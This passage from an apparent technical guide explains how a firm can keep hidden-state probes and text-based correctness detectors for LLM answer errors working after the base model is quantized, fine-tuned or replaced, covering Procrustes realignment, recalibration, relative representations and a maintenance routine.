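For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, A has almost 17 million entries. With fewer than 4,096 prompts, many different maps fit the pairs perfectly, and most of them would work badly on new prompts. Ridge regression deals with this by penalising large entries. Another method, orthogonal Procrustes, allows only rotations and reflections. It first subtracts each version's mean hidden state, μ, and then finds the best rotation Q. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026), which uses the method to move a classifier between networks, gives a correction that builds the rotation into the classifier itself. For a probe, this is

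w_new = Qᵀw

b_new = b + w·μ_old − w_new·μ_new

The repaired probe then takes no more computation than the old one.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, of which 111 needed repair, and it repaired all 111. A repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought the probe above 0.70. This criterion was lenient, but typical results were much better than it required. The best label-free repair returned the personal-information probes to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and the harmful-request probes to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs made the probes worse, so the improvement depends on matching the same prompt in both versions.

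For an error detector, the firm should run both versions over the same stored questions and answers. If each version generated its own answer, the paired hidden states would differ because of the text as well as the model. The firm also has to save the old hidden states before it deletes the old model.

### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

A probe may need recalibration after a model update even if its AUROC barely changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), retraining probes after an update changed their AUROC by a median of no more than 0.01, so the two classes were still separable, but the old threshold no longer gave the intended false-alarm rate. Orthogonal Procrustes restored calibration better than a ridge map in at least five of seven comparisons.

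The firm can check for this problem by counting how many stored correct answers the probe flags before and after the update. In the same paper, a count of this kind on stored prompts correctly identified 94% of the damaged cases and 89% of the undamaged ones. If the hidden states have only shifted, as in the second toy example, subtracting the change in their mean is enough to correct the threshold.

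An update can also change how often the model is wrong. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that quantized models generated names of nonexistent software packages more often. The rate typically rose by a few percentage points with 8-bit quantization and far more with 4-bit. Even a probe that perfectly decodes the compressed model's hidden states could therefore underestimate the chance of an error.

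Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, cannot fix this because it only divides the log-odds by a constant. A stated probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, so it stays at 50% whatever the constant. In *ActMap*, Dardini and Calegari (2026) trained detectors on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, then tested them at the models' natural accuracy. Where the models were right only 7–23% of the time, calibration errors reached 0.15 to 0.24, and temperature scaling did not repair them. The correction to the odds described earlier can fix the problem, as can methods that fit a more flexible curve.

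### Moving a probe to a different model

Two models trained separately can store the same information in unrelated directions. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a probe trained on one can be run on the other. Bakker and Louizos (2026) tested this on trivia questions in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* and got an average AUROC of 0.48, where 0.5 is chance.

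Converting hidden states to a standard shape doesn't make a detector transfer to a new model. Dardini and Calegari's detector compresses the hidden states from every layer and token into a block of the same size for any model. When they trained it on two models and applied it unchanged to a third, the average AUROC for correctness was 0.51. A detector trained on Qwen3-8B scored 0.52 on Qwen3-32B, compared with 0.87 for one trained on Qwen3-32B.

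#### Relative representations

Bakker and Louizos instead describe each hidden state by its similarity to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. For each of 300 anchors, they compute the angle

rᵢ = arccos( g(x)·g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ × ‖g(aᵢ)‖) )

where x is the new input, aᵢ is an anchor, and g joins the hidden states from all the layers into one long vector. The probe reads the 300 angles. They don't change if a model's hidden states rotate: in the toy example, the angle between answers A and B is about 10 degrees before and after the quarter turn. Models with different numbers of layers also produce the same 300 inputs. To move the probe, the firm only has to run the anchors through the new model, without labels.

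The most relevant test predicted, from the first 128 tokens of a solution, whether a model would solve a maths problem. These are the AUROCs, with the first four rows averaged over four models:

| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary probe trained on the target model | 0.779 |
| Relative probe trained on the target model | 0.818 |
| Relative probe from another model, average | 0.752 |
| Relative probe from the most transferable other model | 0.780 |
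| The same method applied to GPT-OSS-20B | 0.524 |
| Relative probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B | 0.787 |

(The researchers chose the most transferable probe by testing it on other models for which they had labels, so the choice used no labels from the target.)

For the first four models, a probe transferred from another model did as well as one trained on the target's own labelled answers. Some of this success may come from recognising difficult problems, since Ashuach and colleagues found that other models' hidden states predict a model's maths errors as well as its own do. On GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred probe failed completely, even though a probe trained on that model worked. A firm couldn't have discovered this failure without labelled answers.

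Transfer to weak models also failed. In a test where the probe predicted which exam option was right, a probe from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter version, but a probe from the larger model scored only 0.505 on the smaller one. These probes weren't predicting the model's errors, but the firm could look for errors by comparing the probe's option with the model's.

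Relative representations may also reduce how much probes degrade after fine-tuning. Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on refusals and tested probes that detect unsafe prompts. Scores fell by 0.048 to 0.098 for ordinary probes and by 0.001 to 0.042 for relative probes that combined six layers. However, relative probes on a single layer usually did worse than ordinary ones on the 7-billion-parameter model. Much of the benefit may therefore come from combining layers, but the comparison did not include an ordinary probe on all six layers, which would have tested this. Keeping the anchors' original hidden states was generally safer than recomputing them with the updated model.

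#### Training only an adapter

Bar-Shalom and colleagues extended ACT-ViT, their image-style detector, to a new base model by training a linear map for that model and keeping the rest of the detector fixed. They tested this with each of their three models in turn as the new one. ACT-ViT beat the best earlier method in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and its average lead across all 15 was about 0.02.

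This approach needs labelled answers from the new model. With 1,000 examples, ACT-ViT beat a linear probe trained on 10,000, but that test used a new dataset with a model already included in ACT-ViT's training. It is less clear how many labels are needed for a completely new model.

### Why text-only detectors also age

A correctness model avoids the problem of moving directions because it reads text. As described earlier, the pooled one that Xiao and colleagues built ranked the answers of two unfamiliar base models at least as well as dedicated models trained on them. Its probabilities were also well calibrated:

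| Base model | Pooled model: AUROC | Dedicated model: AUROC | Pooled model: ECE | Dedicated model: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.876 | 0.853 | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.877 | 0.876 | 0.029 | 0.022 |

None of the transferred probes has comparable results across several models, although this test used only two new models and the same kind of exam questions as in training.

A correctness model can still become outdated, because a new base model makes different errors. Suppose the firm's error rate falls from 9% to 3%. If everything else stays the same, an answer that the detector rates 30% likely to be wrong now has only a 12% chance of being wrong, so the old threshold withholds too many answers. Recalibration isn't enough if the new model also phrases its wrong answers differently or fails on other subjects.

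The detector may also have learned fewer facts than the model it judges. If the detector's best guess for the museum is 1987 and a better base model correctly writes 1986, the detector may flag the right answer. In the earlier comparison by Xiao's group, the weaker Llama3-70B judged Qwen2.5-72B's answers less well than Qwen2.5-72B itself did. Qwen3-32B's untrained judgement of its own answers reached 0.861, only 0.016 below the pooled correctness model. When the firm upgrades its base model, it may therefore have to build the detector from a stronger model too.

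### A maintenance routine

The firm should test the detector before any new version of the base model reaches users. What it does next depends on the event:

| Event | Probe | Correctness model |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Compare scores on stored answers and reset the threshold if necessary | Measure the error rate and recalibrate if it has changed |
| Fine-tuning | Realign if the AUROC has fallen, and retrain if that fails | Recalibrate on fresh answers, and retrain if the ranking is worse |
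| Replacement | Collect new labels and train a new probe | Test the old detector, recalibrate it, and add the new model's answers to its training data |

The firm can first check a probe without new labels. It runs stored, graded answers through both versions of the base model and compares the probe's AUROC on each. The probe should not have been trained on these answers. A fall of 0.05, Duan's cut-off, is a reasonable trigger for realignment. After realigning, the firm repeats the check on answers it didn't use to fit the map. If the probe is still weak, the firm can retrain it on the new version's hidden states for the stored answers, using the existing labels because the text is the same.

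This check shows only whether the probe can read the new hidden states. To find out whether a detector of either kind catches the new model's errors, the firm has to grade answers from that model. Grading the 700 answers suggested earlier would reveal a collapse in the detector's performance. To measure an AUROC near 0.75 to within 0.05, the firm needs about 130 errors, so it has to grade about 1,450 answers if the error rate is 9%, or 4,300 if it is 3%. If it reuses held-out questions and 80% of the answers are unchanged, it has to grade only 290 of the 1,450.

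If the test shows that the detector's AUROC has held up but its probabilities are off, the firm recalibrates the detector and resets the threshold. If the AUROC has fallen, the firm retrains the detector. If the detector is a correctness model, the firm should also test the model it was built from on the held-out questions. If that model is now much less accurate than the base model, the firm should train a stronger model as the detector, using all its stored answers. After the base model is replaced, the recalibrated correctness model can check answers while the firm collects labels for a new probe, but only if the correctness model passes the test on fresh answers. The firm also needs to retest the corrector.

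A firm with dozens of probes may not be able to test them all at once after an update. Duan trained a model to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before the update. Checking the 30% of probes it ranked most likely to fail caught up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than choosing the same number by simpler methods.

Some changes arrive without notice, especially if the firm rents its base model. The firm can watch for them at no extra cost by tracking the share of answers that the detector flags. If the detector normally flags 17% of 10,000 daily answers, chance alone will rarely move that share by more than one percentage point. A jump to 20% means the model, the users' questions or the serving software has changed, and the firm should grade a fresh sample.
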